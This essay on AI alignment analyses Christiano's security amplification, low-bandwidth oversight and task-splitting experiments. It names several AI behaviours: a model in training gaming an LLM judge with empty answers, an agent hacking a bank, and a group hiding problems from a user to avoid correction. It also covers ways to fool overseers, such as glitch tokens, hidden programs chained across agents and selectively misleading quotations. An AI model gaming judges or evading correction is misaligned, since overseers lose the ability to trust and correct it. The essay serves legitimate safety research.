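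The agents around the faulty one have to provide the protection. They can ask the question in many randomly varied forms, compare the answers to similar questions, and check an abstract description of the question for signs that intuition is unreliable there. They can also treat the answer as one piece of evidence among others. The attacker then needs an intuition that fails in most of the variations, arouses no suspicion, and is weighted heavily enough to determine the conclusion.

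Splitting contributes little, because it leaves the faulty step whole. Asking the question in varied forms is a kind of voting and removes only the errors that depend on the details. If an intuition passed every check, Christiano again doubted there would be grounds to call it a weakness. Like his answer about fixed points, this makes the scheme hard to refute. Anything that passes the checks no longer clearly counts as an attack, though someone outside the system might still see that the result was terrible.

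### Why it could not work alone

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that it was now clear to him that meta-execution "on its own can't work". He didn't explain why there. The nearest thing to an explanation is in *Prize for probable problems*, the discussion page of his 2018 contest for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. There he told a reader that one of their earlier comments had ruled out some lines of argument about security amplification and forced him to lower his goals. He believed that the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

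The comment was probably about translation, an example that Christiano credits to the forum contributor Wei Dai in *Universality and security amplification*. Someone who has learnt French from many examples may be able to translate a sentence without being able to explain how. If nobody may look at the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the agents may know no French and can only recommend a dictionary. Christiano proposed to continue splitting and accept the loss, which would produce an "impoverished overseer" able to respond only to the billion most common queries. He hoped that a large group of such overseers could make up for lost skills by drawing on outside information, including human experts. But that requires deciding which outside information is safe to use, a problem that meta-execution doesn't solve.

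Wei Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that splitting inputs would damage more than specialised skills. People also rely on knowledge they can't put into words when they work out what a request means, or how to help someone while leaving that person in control. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally and miss their ambiguities. Learning these skills from outside experts doesn't solve this, because a large input might corrupt the expert and a small one wouldn't draw out everything the expert knows.

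In reply, Christiano distinguished incompetence from a failure to cooperate. Suppose a user asks an agent to make money, and it hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. He regarded this as a mistake that a competent agent would probably avoid. An agent that hid the hacking so that the user couldn't correct it would no longer be corrigible. He thought this behaviour easier to rule out, because the agent has to actively escape correction. His answer reduces what the scheme has to guarantee, but the overseer still needs to understand enough to be useful, and Wei Dai doubted that it would.

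Another contestant, Eric Langlois, won $3,000 for an objection about the group as a whole. Meta-execution can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, so a group able to answer general questions might also follow a program hidden in its input, even though each agent sees only a harmless step. Langlois compared this to attacks on ordinary software in which the attacker chains together fragments of existing code instead of adding new code. William Saunders, another participant, added that agents who see very little may also be worse at noticing such an attack, so the group could lose the security that its members gain. The objection shows that protecting every agent isn't enough to protect the group, but it doesn't establish that harmful inputs of this kind are easy to find, which is what matters under Christiano's definition of security.

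### Trials with people

Christiano pointed out that people could test much of this by playing the agents themselves. They could compare split judgements with direct ones, and they could pick a simple idea and see whether a person can make decisions without ever encountering it, even when someone designs the inputs to bring it up. He had spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. This made him significantly more optimistic about his claims, though he remained unsure whether meta-execution was a practical way to automate programming.

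In a second informal trial, Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about what an image shows. They support each claim with simpler ones until they reach a claim about the colour of a single pixel, which the judge may check. He believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and took this as a sign that a group could classify an image without any member seeing it.

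The research organisation Ought studied task splitting more systematically in its project *Factored Cognition*. Factored cognition means breaking reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, as amplification requires.

In late 2018 the organisation held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar groups. In most sessions, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, usually with 90 seconds per piece of work. According to Ought (2018), questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they solved only a few. The organisers found splitting the work neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. They decided that the time limit had mainly made people frantic, and that it would be better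 to limit how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

In a second experiment that autumn, run as a relay, each participant spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle and then left notes for someone who had never seen it. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, but solved only four. In a comment on *Solving math problems by relay*, one participant recalled opening a ten-page document and sometimes needing the whole turn to read what others had tried. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

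The relay was less efficient than one person working alone. The organisers couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software caused this, and some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles in any case. Neither experiment included an attacker.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), came closer to Christiano's case of the compelling argument. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them that were either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert supported each claim, true or false, with an argument built from quotations, with subclaims in the longer version. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotations that undermined each step. Judges then saw one step without the others and estimated how likely its conclusion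 was, given the evidence. The whole argument failed if any step looked weak.

At least four people judged each step, for a total of 2,722 judgements. A step passed if a chosen point in the range of its judgements, such as the median, exceeded a chosen threshold. The table shows the results with the settings that worked best at each level, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. The first two rows cover 51 claims and the last covers 49.

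| What the judges assessed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations, in one step | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim with subclaims and quotations, in about four steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

With four steps, the judges rejected all but one of the false claims, but also more than half of the true ones. The result is fragile because people disagreed widely about the same step. For example, using the median judgement and a threshold of 75 percent lowers accuracy to 55 percent. The one-step arguments serve as a rough comparison with no splitting, since a single judge saw all the evidence offered for the claim. Ought couldn't show that the four-step version did significantly better.

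The mistakes are more informative than the totals. At a more lenient setting, nine false claims got through, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which made the claim look likely. Other parts of the review showed that they were older, but no short quotation could make this clear. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then

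P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

An attacker could exploit this by choosing quotations that are all genuine but mislead because of what they leave out. A judge who sees only one piece has little chance of noticing the omission.

Ought proposed letting the second expert state objections in words as well as quotations, and using larger trees with simpler steps. But larger trees require more reliable judges, because wrongly rejecting a single step is enough to reject a true claim. If judges accept each sound step 90 percent of the time, a true claim with four steps is accepted 66 percent of the time, and one with 40 steps only 1.5 percent of the time.

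The experiment used no machine learning, as Owain Evans, one of the researchers, noted when announcing it. Ought's project page lists no later experiments with people. The next entries, from September 2022, are a programming library and a tutorial for building programs out of many calls to language models.

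## The argument that each round makes attacks harder to find

Christiano's argument that meta-execution makes a group harder to attack works like a proof by induction. It starts from questions simple enough to be safe and extends that safety to more complex ones, so Christiano needed a measure of how complex a question is. A question here means anything someone can ask over a text channel, including a long conversation.

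### From safe questions to safe groups

The argument assumes that every question has a complexity k. Agents split a question into simpler ones, and split those again, until they reach questions of complexity k_0, which are too simple to split. The simplest attack on a single agent has complexity k_A.

1. k_A is greater than k_0, so the questions that agents can't split are all too simple to be attacks.
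2. Every question above k_0 splits into questions of strictly lower complexity.
3. A question of complexity k_A therefore reaches the members of the group as pieces simpler than k_A, and none of these pieces is an attack.
4. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than k_A.

Repeating the step means building a new group whose members are themselves groups. Christiano hoped that enough repetitions would leave no attack simple enough for an attacker to feasibly find.

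He listed five things that the argument needs:

- a procedure for splitting questions
- a suitable definition of complexity
- a reason to believe that every question above k_0 splits into strictly simpler ones
- a reason to believe that every question below k_0 is safe
- a reason to believe that the group is corrigible whenever all its members are

Meta-execution was his candidate for the procedure. The last item is a separate problem, because a group of sound agents can behave badly even if nobody attacks them.

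### Complexity as improbability

To define complexity, Christiano imagined being asked to pick a question at random. He would choose randomly among all the strategies he could use, except actively evil ones. He might type random characters, or recall an event from his life and ask something about it. Half the time, he would generate a random question, imagine a group answering it, and pick one of the subquestions that came up.

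Let µ(Q) be the probability that this process produces question Q. The complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits. Length matters less than how readily someone would think of the question, so a long question about a familiar subject can be less complex than a short string of random letters.

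The same measure applies to an attacker who chooses among many questions with probabilities η(Q). The complexity of that strategy is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)). This is roughly the logarithm of the number of innocent questions someone would have to draw to get one typical of the attacker.

Christiano included subquestions in the process so that he could compare a question with its parts. Suppose that Q′ can arise as a subquestion of Q₁, Q₂ and so on, each of which splits into N subquestions. Since the process picks a random subquestion half of the time,

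µ(Q′) ≥ (1/2N) × Σ µ(Qᵢ).

Q′ is simpler than one of these questions if µ gives it a higher probability. The inequality guarantees this when that question accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the sum. In other words, someone who sees only the subquestion must have less than a 1/(2N) chance of guessing which question it came from. With 16 subquestions the limit is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original question.

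Christiano's example is the subquestion "when did [a] happen?" It could come from asking whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, or whether [a] resulted from the Spanish flu. Many other questions also depend on a date, so the subquestion reveals little about the original question. A subquestion that merely rewords the original discards almost no information, so the inequality does not guarantee that it is simpler.

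If every split lowers complexity by at least d bits, the simplest attack after n rounds has a complexity of at least

k_A + nd.

With d = 3, ten rounds add 30 bits and make the simplest attack about a billion times less probable. A steady gain in bits would therefore multiply the difficulty of an attack each round, as Christiano wanted. However, the second premise is only that complexity falls. If the falls get smaller each round, the total gain may level off.

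Making each attack less probable also does not necessarily make attacks harder to find. Suppose a single agent has one attack, with a complexity of 30 bits, and that 64 equally probable questions lead to it when the group splits them. Each of the 64 can have a complexity of 31 bits, so every attack on the group is more complex than the attack on the agent. But together they come up 32 times as often as that attack, and an attacker could use any of them. Christiano treated the complexity of the simplest attack as equivalent to the number of draws needed to find an attack, but the two match only if one attack accounts for most of the probability.

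Christiano wrote that "there's no way that this is the right definition to use". He expected that a better one would need a way of splitting questions that makes the network linking them to their subquestions a small-set expander, meaning that every small set of points has many links to points outside it. Presumably this would rule out small clusters of questions that mostly lead back to one another and never get simpler. He called the analysis important and invited others to take it up.

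### Searching for the simplest attack

The first premise initially concerns people, because a human overseer answers the simplest questions. Christiano had in mind a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who had been briefed on every danger anyone could think of, and he proposed a brute-force search for simple attacks on this person.

Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Christiano guessed that people making a slight effort to find attacks would succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If they succeeded 50 times as often, ten people could find as many attacks in a year as 100 million random questions would. Red teams could write these questions, and developers could mix them with the questions used to collect training data.

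Christiano would have been surprised if the search found an attack on a careful overseer, and he thought people could probably strengthen the overseer against any attack it did find. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He wasn't sure where between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

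Only the lower figure can feasibly be tested. Ten people with the full thousandfold advantage would need 5 × 10²⁰ years to match 10³⁰ random questions. Even at 10⁸, a search that finds nothing isn't conclusive, because a question with a probability of exactly one in 10⁸ has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 10⁸ random draws.

A more serious difficulty is that attackers don't have to choose questions at random. Complexity measures how rare an attack is among innocently chosen questions, which may be a poor guide to how much work it takes to construct. If slight effort can improve the odds of finding an attack up to a thousandfold, an attacker who understands the overseer well could improve them far more. A strict limit on what the overseer may read would remove this advantage if every permitted input is safe.

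### An overseer with a fixed set of inputs

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, pointed out that Christiano's writing can be read as describing two different overseers. One, the high-bandwidth overseer, is a person who receives a request in ordinary language and has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with it. This person can read as much of the input as time allows, as well as the results of any work passed to others.

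A low-bandwidth overseer can read only inputs from a fixed, finite set and sees anything else only as a pointer. This restriction applies to the answers to subquestions as well as the original request.

A limit on complexity produces such a set. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 10⁸ questions can each have a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more. Saunders estimated how much an overseer could read with sets of the two sizes Christiano mentioned.

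| Kind of input | Set of 10⁸ inputs | Set of 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary phrases from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary strings of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Arbitrary images in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

These limits allow more words of typical English than of arbitrary phrases, because each word in typical English is partly predictable from the others. They are still far tighter than the limits in the trials with people. Ought's suggested limit of 400 characters is about 70 words, nearly twice the amount that Christiano considered fairly unsafe.

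Because the set of inputs is finite, someone could record the overseer's response to each one and replace the overseer with the resulting lookup table. If the overseer varies its response to an input, the table can record each response and its frequency. At 200,000 responses a year, filling in a table of 10⁸ entries once would take 500 person-years. Nobody could write out a table of 10³⁰ entries, but the equivalence holds in principle. As Saunders put it, anyone who doubts that an amplified lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

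The table also makes the restriction attractive, because researchers can think about each response in advance, for much longer than an overseer could while answering. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders argued that the relevant test was whether a community of AI researchers, given a long time, could train a person and a group of assistants to find an ambiguity, rather than whether that person would notice it in 15 minutes.

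If every entry is safe, even a brilliant attacker can't corrupt an individual copy, because no copy reads anything outside the table. The group may still be vulnerable, because the hidden program Langlois described could run across a series of individually safe entries.

Christiano thought that a high-bandwidth overseer might also work. According to Saunders, he saw some chance of training the final model to behave acceptably in the worst case even if its overseer was insecure. But he considered low-bandwidth oversight the most likely solution to weaknesses in the overseer.

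### Whether a small core can reason about anything

Splitting questions finely achieves little if the group can no longer answer them. An overseer is universal if enough copies of it, combined over many rounds, can become arbitrarily capable. This excludes knowledge the group would have to get from outside, such as French. If the overseer isn't universal, the groups stop improving at some point, however many copies they contain.

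If people are universal at all, then some set of questions is enough, such as all those that a person could put into words in a lifetime. Finding a small set is much harder. Let k_U be the lowest complexity limit at which an overseer is still universal. The scheme then needs

k_U ≤ k_0 < k_A.

The limit must be high enough for the group to reason and low enough to exclude attacks. Christiano guessed that k_A is between 27 and 100 bits but gave no figure for k_U. If k_U is larger than k_A, no limit can satisfy both requirements.

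Meta-execution can in principle run any program, but someone would have to supply the program, and the copies would only carry out its steps. For the group to work out its own approach to an unfamiliar problem, answering the small questions must involve enough judgement to decide what to do next.

Wei Dai made a similar point in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. He argued that overseers who can't use their native understanding of people become "human transistors" carrying out someone else's algorithm, which researchers might as well run on a computer. Christiano replied that the algorithm might work but be exponentially slow, and that amplification and distillation could then turn it into something fast enough to compete. He added that people reading small inputs can still express much more than hand-written code, though he considered speed the more important advantage.

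Christiano estimated that, if amplification worked well, there was about a 50 percent chance that researchers would have to understand the core explicitly. In the remaining cases, he expected a messy core learnt from people.

An explicit core would give up much of what made the approach attractive. The AI learns from a high-bandwidth overseer's common sense and unspoken knowledge of what people want. With low-bandwidth oversight, according to Saunders, people must first work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI then learns from that reasoning.

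This requires researchers to solve several hard problems before training starts. They have to split tasks into tiny pieces while keeping the group both capable and corrigible, and they need a definition of corrigibility precise enough to check that they have done so. They also have to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it down as a procedure. Working through these requirements left Saunders more nervous about the approach. He warned against judging it by combining the intuitive appeal of high-bandwidth oversight with Christiano's optimism, which was about the low-bandwidth version.

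A comment on Saunders's post proposed a hybrid in which a high-bandwidth group designs the core for a low-bandwidth one. Another reader objected that a malicious input could corrupt the first group and lead it to produce a fake core containing the same input, which could then corrupt whoever inspected it. A reply suggested that the design work might need only a fairly small group. For example, if each copy has a one in 10¹⁷ chance of becoming corrupted, a group of 10²⁰ copies will almost certainly contain some corrupted ones, while a group of 10¹⁵ has about a 1 percent chance of containing any. Using a smaller group makes accidental corruption less likely, but it helps much less against an attacker who can choose what the group reads.

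### Skills that people can't explain

Christiano was prepared to lose abilities that people can use but can't explain, such as the French speaker's ability to translate. Another example, from Wei Dai in the discussion of Saunders's post, is that people can reliably tell apart photographs of two people who look alike, often without knowing which features they rely on. Debaters who argue about an image down to a single pixel have no obvious way to settle such a case, because neither can state the difference. The honest debater's success in Christiano's three rounds therefore may not extend to every kind of image.

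Christiano believed that a group could still translate by working out the meaning explicitly and expressing it in the other language. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai asked him to show how this would work on a sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. The sentence has 20 words, or roughly 53 bits at the rate implied by Saunders's figures, so an overseer limited to 27 bits could not read it all at once.

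In Christiano's outline, the group tries every way of dividing the sentence in two. It lists the plausible meanings of each half, works out what each pair would mean together, and judges how plausible the results are. Wei Dai had chosen the sentence because it was subtly ambiguous. Christiano doubted that the group would reach the second meaning without searching a very large database of usage or working through nearby meanings that someone might have confused with the first. Under this outline, translation from fragments looks possible but very laborious.

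Wei Dai saw another problem with the loop. Machine learning systems at the time could learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but he knew of none that could learn linguistics well enough to work out how to translate from linguistic principles. A group that has to master linguistics first may fall behind an ordinary translation system, even if its core is universal. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on amplification, since each distilled model has to be able to learn the intermediate steps.

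He also conceded part of Wei Dai's broader objection, that an overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally. He agreed that a small core could not reliably detect ambiguities, but he hoped for one that would get better at modelling users and noticing ambiguities as the group grew, without coming to work against the users. He called the objection reasonable but not decisive. Before very powerful AI arrived, he wanted to see progress towards a core that researchers could test, and experiments showing how complex tasks split into simple ones.

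### Security against performance

In the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, Wei Dai argued that a system that split tasks finely enough to be aligned could not match the best performance available, though one that split them less finely could. A developer willing to take the risk could get a better translator by using Christiano's own design and letting each overseer read whole sentences.

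Christiano answered that he was trying to match a particular set of learning methods, mainly forms of reinforcement learning, and not every possible way of making an AI more capable. These methods can't draw on a translator's intuitions unless someone lets them learn from the translator. If a useful source of information might be harmful, using it is a problem whether the AI learns from it or only consults it. In the translation case, developers would have to reason about human psychology to decide what they could safely learn from people.

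This answer makes the goal more achievable, but a low-bandwidth group may still have to recover its lost skills from people whom a bad input could corrupt. Christiano acknowledged that his definition of the alignment problem would include learning from a harmful source, but didn't consider it a particularly important part.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders described a trade-off in how much overseers can read. Overseers who can read a lot may be competent but stop trying to cooperate, while those who read very little may keep trying but lack the competence. He was uncertain whether any limit in between would give enough of both.

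## Whether the simplest inputs are safe for a language model overseer

Christiano's security argument depends on the smallest inputs containing no attack, and he based his estimates on a careful, well-briefed person. Those estimates don't automatically apply when a language model is the overseer. A model can go wrong on a short piece of text that no person would find confusing, because it learnt to read differently.

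### How much a single token can carry

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model reads it. Tokens are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Picking one token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂ 100,000, or about 17, bits.

A single token has far less than the 27 bits of complexity (10⁸ questions) that Christiano considered fairly safe for a person. His measure depends on how often an innocent person would come up with an input, and few people type random tokens. But if someone did so once in a thousand draws, each token would still have a probability of one in 10⁸. A single token that reliably made the model stop cooperating would therefore violate the argument's starting assumption.

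### Searching a whole vocabulary

Researchers have found many "glitch tokens", on which models misbehave. Developers usually build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A username that is common in the first collection may get its own token but rarely appear in the second, so the model never learns what the token stands for.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for tokens whose internal representations showed little sign of training. They shortlisted the most suspicious 2 percent, asked each model to repeat them, and confirmed a token as faulty if the model gave it less than a 1 percent chance of appearing in the reply. They typically confirmed between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary as faulty. For one model they also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens and found 191 faulty ones, 16 more than the shortlist had found. Missing those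 16 is acceptable when tidying up a tokenizer, but not in a security argument.

Full searches are now routine on open models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on 12 to 20 percent of tokens. These rates are much higher than the earlier ones mainly because the test is stricter, though the models failed even to repeat 7 to 10 percent of tokens.

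Most of these failures are ordinary mistakes. In one example, a model recognised an icon library when its name contained a space, but described a building game when the space was missing. Christiano would class this as incompetence, since the model isn't hiding anything from the user. A more worrying test put glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent of them, and to 6.1 percent after a repair that changed only how the models read those tokens. Misreading can evidently weaken a model's trained refusals. However, this test used whole requests, and the vocabulary searches tested only how models read tokens, so neither shows whether any token on its own makes a model uncooperative.

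The repair replaces a faulty token with a sequence of working tokens that spell the same text. A search tries up to eight sequences for each faulty token and keeps the one that works best. This cut the average share of faulty tokens from 14.9 to 2.3 percent without affecting any token that already worked. Building the list of replacements took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors. Developers have to rebuild the list whenever the model's weights change, which happens every round in amplification, but this takes little computation compared with training.

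Developers could ban the tokens they can't repair. In Qwen3.8-27B, about 5 percent of the faulty tokens have no alternative spelling because they are very short units or single bytes. Banning them would leave the overseer unable to read some text.

The repair work also shows that passing a test of a single token guarantees little. On Qwen3.8-27B, about 500 replacements passed seven screening questions but failed a final test that worded the same tasks differently. Tokens that work separately can also fail when placed next to each other. When Tang and colleagues ranked sequences without considering how neighbouring tokens interact, the share of faulty tokens they repaired fell from 87.5 to 81.7 percent.

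### Judges that accept empty answers

Marking another model's work is much closer to oversight than spelling is, and developers already use language models as judges whose verdicts serve as a training signal. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe noticing a problem with such a judge when one of their training runs collapsed. The model in training had cut its answers down to a few introductory words with no solution after them, and the judge kept marking them correct. This attack emerged during training without anyone designing it.

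Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten answers with no content, on five sets of questions. Each judge also saw the question and the correct answer. The worst case in the table is the highest rate for any of these answers on any one set of questions.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
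| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with no training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 marked answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on those and 20,000 near-empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The remedy was to cut 20,000 answers to their first sentences and add them to the training data, labelled as wrong. None of these shortened answers matched the ten test answers. Ordinary training as a judge had already removed most of the weakness, and the extra examples removed most of the rest. The retrained judge agreed with human markers about as well as the one trained without the extra examples.

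Voting did not reliably fix the problem. Zhao and colleagues had the judges reason in writing and took the majority of five verdicts. The average rate fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent for the larger Qwen model but rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent for the smaller one. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of voting from that of the written reasoning.

Even if ten known answers rarely fool a judge, others still might. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) found new short answers, at least one of which fooled the retrained judge on 2 to 10 percent of questions. It also found that retraining a different judge on such failures cut that judge's failure rate from 99.4 to 3.7 percent.

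It isn't obvious whether an empty answer counts as a simple input. The answer carries very few bits, but the judge reads it together with a question. At the rate implied by the figures in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a 40-word question alone comes to about 100 bits, so the whole input is far above Christiano's limit. But the attack works on so many questions that the attacker doesn't need to choose one, so the strategy for producing a harmful input is simple even though each such input is complex. Suppose an innocent person asks the judge to mark an answer once in a thousand draws, and leaves the answer blank in one of every thousand such requests. That person would produce the attack by chance about once in a million draws, which corresponds to 20 bits.

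A strict limit on inputs would block this attack, since an overseer restricted to 27 bits could never read the whole question. It would also stop the overseer from marking the answer in the usual way, but one result suggests that the trade can be worthwhile. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the two answers to compare, the larger Qwen model became much harder to fool on tasks where comparing the answers was enough. The average rate at which it was fooled fell from 87.6 percent to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on harder mathematics, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on open-ended reasoning questions.

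### The case for checking every input

Christiano's proposed search for simple attacks is much easier to run on a model than on a person, because a person remembers earlier questions and gets tired. A model with fixed weights can start afresh on every input, and many copies can run in parallel. At a million inputs per second, testing a set of 10⁸ inputs would take 100 seconds.

Developers could then repair or ban every input that fails and run the search again. They could also save the responses and use them instead of the model, as the lookup-table argument allows. At a kilobyte each, 10⁸ responses would fill 100 gigabytes. On this view, glitch tokens and gullible judges are the kind of fault that a complete search is meant to find, so they don't refute the starting assumption. Developers could establish by testing that the simplest inputs are safe for a model, which has to remain an educated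 guess for a person.

The reply is strong, but it depends on what a test can establish. One difficulty is the randomness in models' answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it chose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, 74 percent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

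One harmless answer therefore doesn't show that an input is safe. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of runs needed by sampling from a version of the model that they had pushed towards harmful answers. They then weighted each answer by how probable it was under the original model compared with the altered one. This method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but a complete search with 500 runs per input still takes 500 times as much compute as one with a single run per input. Always taking the most probable token makes repeated runs unnecessary, but it removes the random variation in wording that Christiano's defence against a magic phrase relies on.

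The harder problem is recognising a bad response. A program can check whether a model has spelt a token correctly, but deciding whether a response is honest and cooperative takes judgement. One person reviewing 200,000 responses a year could check one response to each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 in about six months, but doing the same for every pair of tokens would take 50,000 years. A model therefore has to do most of the reviewing for inputs longer than one token. Because it has to read each input together with the response, its own inputs are longer than the ones it is checking.

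### Where exhaustive checking stops

A vocabulary of V tokens gives Vⁿ strings of n tokens. The table uses V = 100,000 and again an assumed rate of a million inputs per second, with each input run once.

| Length | Number of strings | Bits | Time to check all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁵ | 17 | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | 33 | 2.8 hours |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 32 years |
| 6 tokens | 10³⁰ | 100 | 3 × 10¹⁶ years |

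Researchers have already run tests on the scale of the second row, though only on tiny models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran models with one, two and four layers on 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds. The models' vocabulary of 48,262 tokens forms only 2.3 billion pairs, so each run used more inputs than it would take to test every pair. Testing every string of three tokens would take about 26,000 times as many inputs as one of these runs.

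Exhaustive checking is therefore easy for one token, feasible for two and barely possible for three. With a thousand times more hardware, checking three tokens would take 12 days, but checking four would still take about 3,000 years. Even if the cost of a run fell tenfold every year, each additional token would take another five years to become feasible. There are 10³⁰ possible six-token inputs, the number that Christiano considered fairly unsafe.

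Developers could permit the most probable inputs rather than every string up to some length, since most random strings are useless to an overseer. Checking a set of 10¹² inputs would take 12 days. Such a set corresponds to about 40 bits, or roughly 15 words of typical English, well above the 27 bits Christiano was comfortable with for a person. But nobody has shown that a group could reason about anything it needs to in 15-word messages.

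For larger sets, developers have to estimate the risk from a sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each query in a small set was to produce harmful output, then extended the trend among the ten riskiest to predict the risk of the worst query in a larger set. This is close to Christiano's question of how many draws it takes to find an attack. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the sample, and an attacker has no reason to limit themselves to that source. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so finding that one input is safe doesn't show that similar inputs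 are.

Other methods try to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. Wu and Hilton tried both searching for inputs that trigger a chosen output and extrapolating from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Searching was more accurate, but it gives no useful estimate when it fails to find a trigger. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) improved on the extrapolation in some tests, still with small models and with probabilities between one in 10⁵ and one in 10⁹. Even a correct estimate of one in 10⁹ would give little assurance against someone who can choose the input, because if that fraction of six-token strings were harmful, there would be 10²¹ of them.

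## Whether a group of well-behaved agents behaves well

Even if a search showed that every permitted input was safe, Christiano's argument would still need the last assumption on his list, that a group is corrigible whenever all its members are. Unlike failures from accumulated chance errors, a failure of the group to be corrigible could occur even when no member fails. Christiano called this an important open problem, though a tangent from his main subject, the weaknesses of the human overseer.

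### Selection and innocent steps

Christiano described two ways in which the premise could fail, and he didn't claim that there were no others.

Selection could make a group of well-behaved agents behave badly. Agents in a large group pass on ideas, habits and ways of working, and those that spread most easily can become common whether or not they help the user. Christiano worried that such patterns might eventually act like powerful agents with aims of their own. He thought reliability and security amplification would probably solve this, since both work on groups as well as individuals, but he lacked the tools to analyse the problem and found it confusing.

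The group might also produce harmful optimisation by combining innocent steps. In Christiano's example, an agent asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. The group acts on the answer. A helpful assistant might ask either question, but together they produce a system that pursues a fixed description of the user's wishes, even where the description is wrong. For example, the description might say that the user wants a project finished by Friday but omit that she would want to hear about problems. Hiding a problem from her may then count as the best behaviour, because she might stop the work if she knew. If the group hides it, the group is resisting correction even though no agent set out to deceive her.

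To prevent this, the person whose judgement the agents copy needs more than good sense. They have to understand which kinds of optimisation make a system incorrigible, and avoid them. Christiano thought a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage this already, but he was relying on progress in the theory.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the same problem in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. He argued that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned, and compared such a system to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room gives sensible answers in Chinese. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese,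 since the person doesn't. Yudkowsky argued instead that the room can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't, and that the person then can't control what the room orders at a restaurant.

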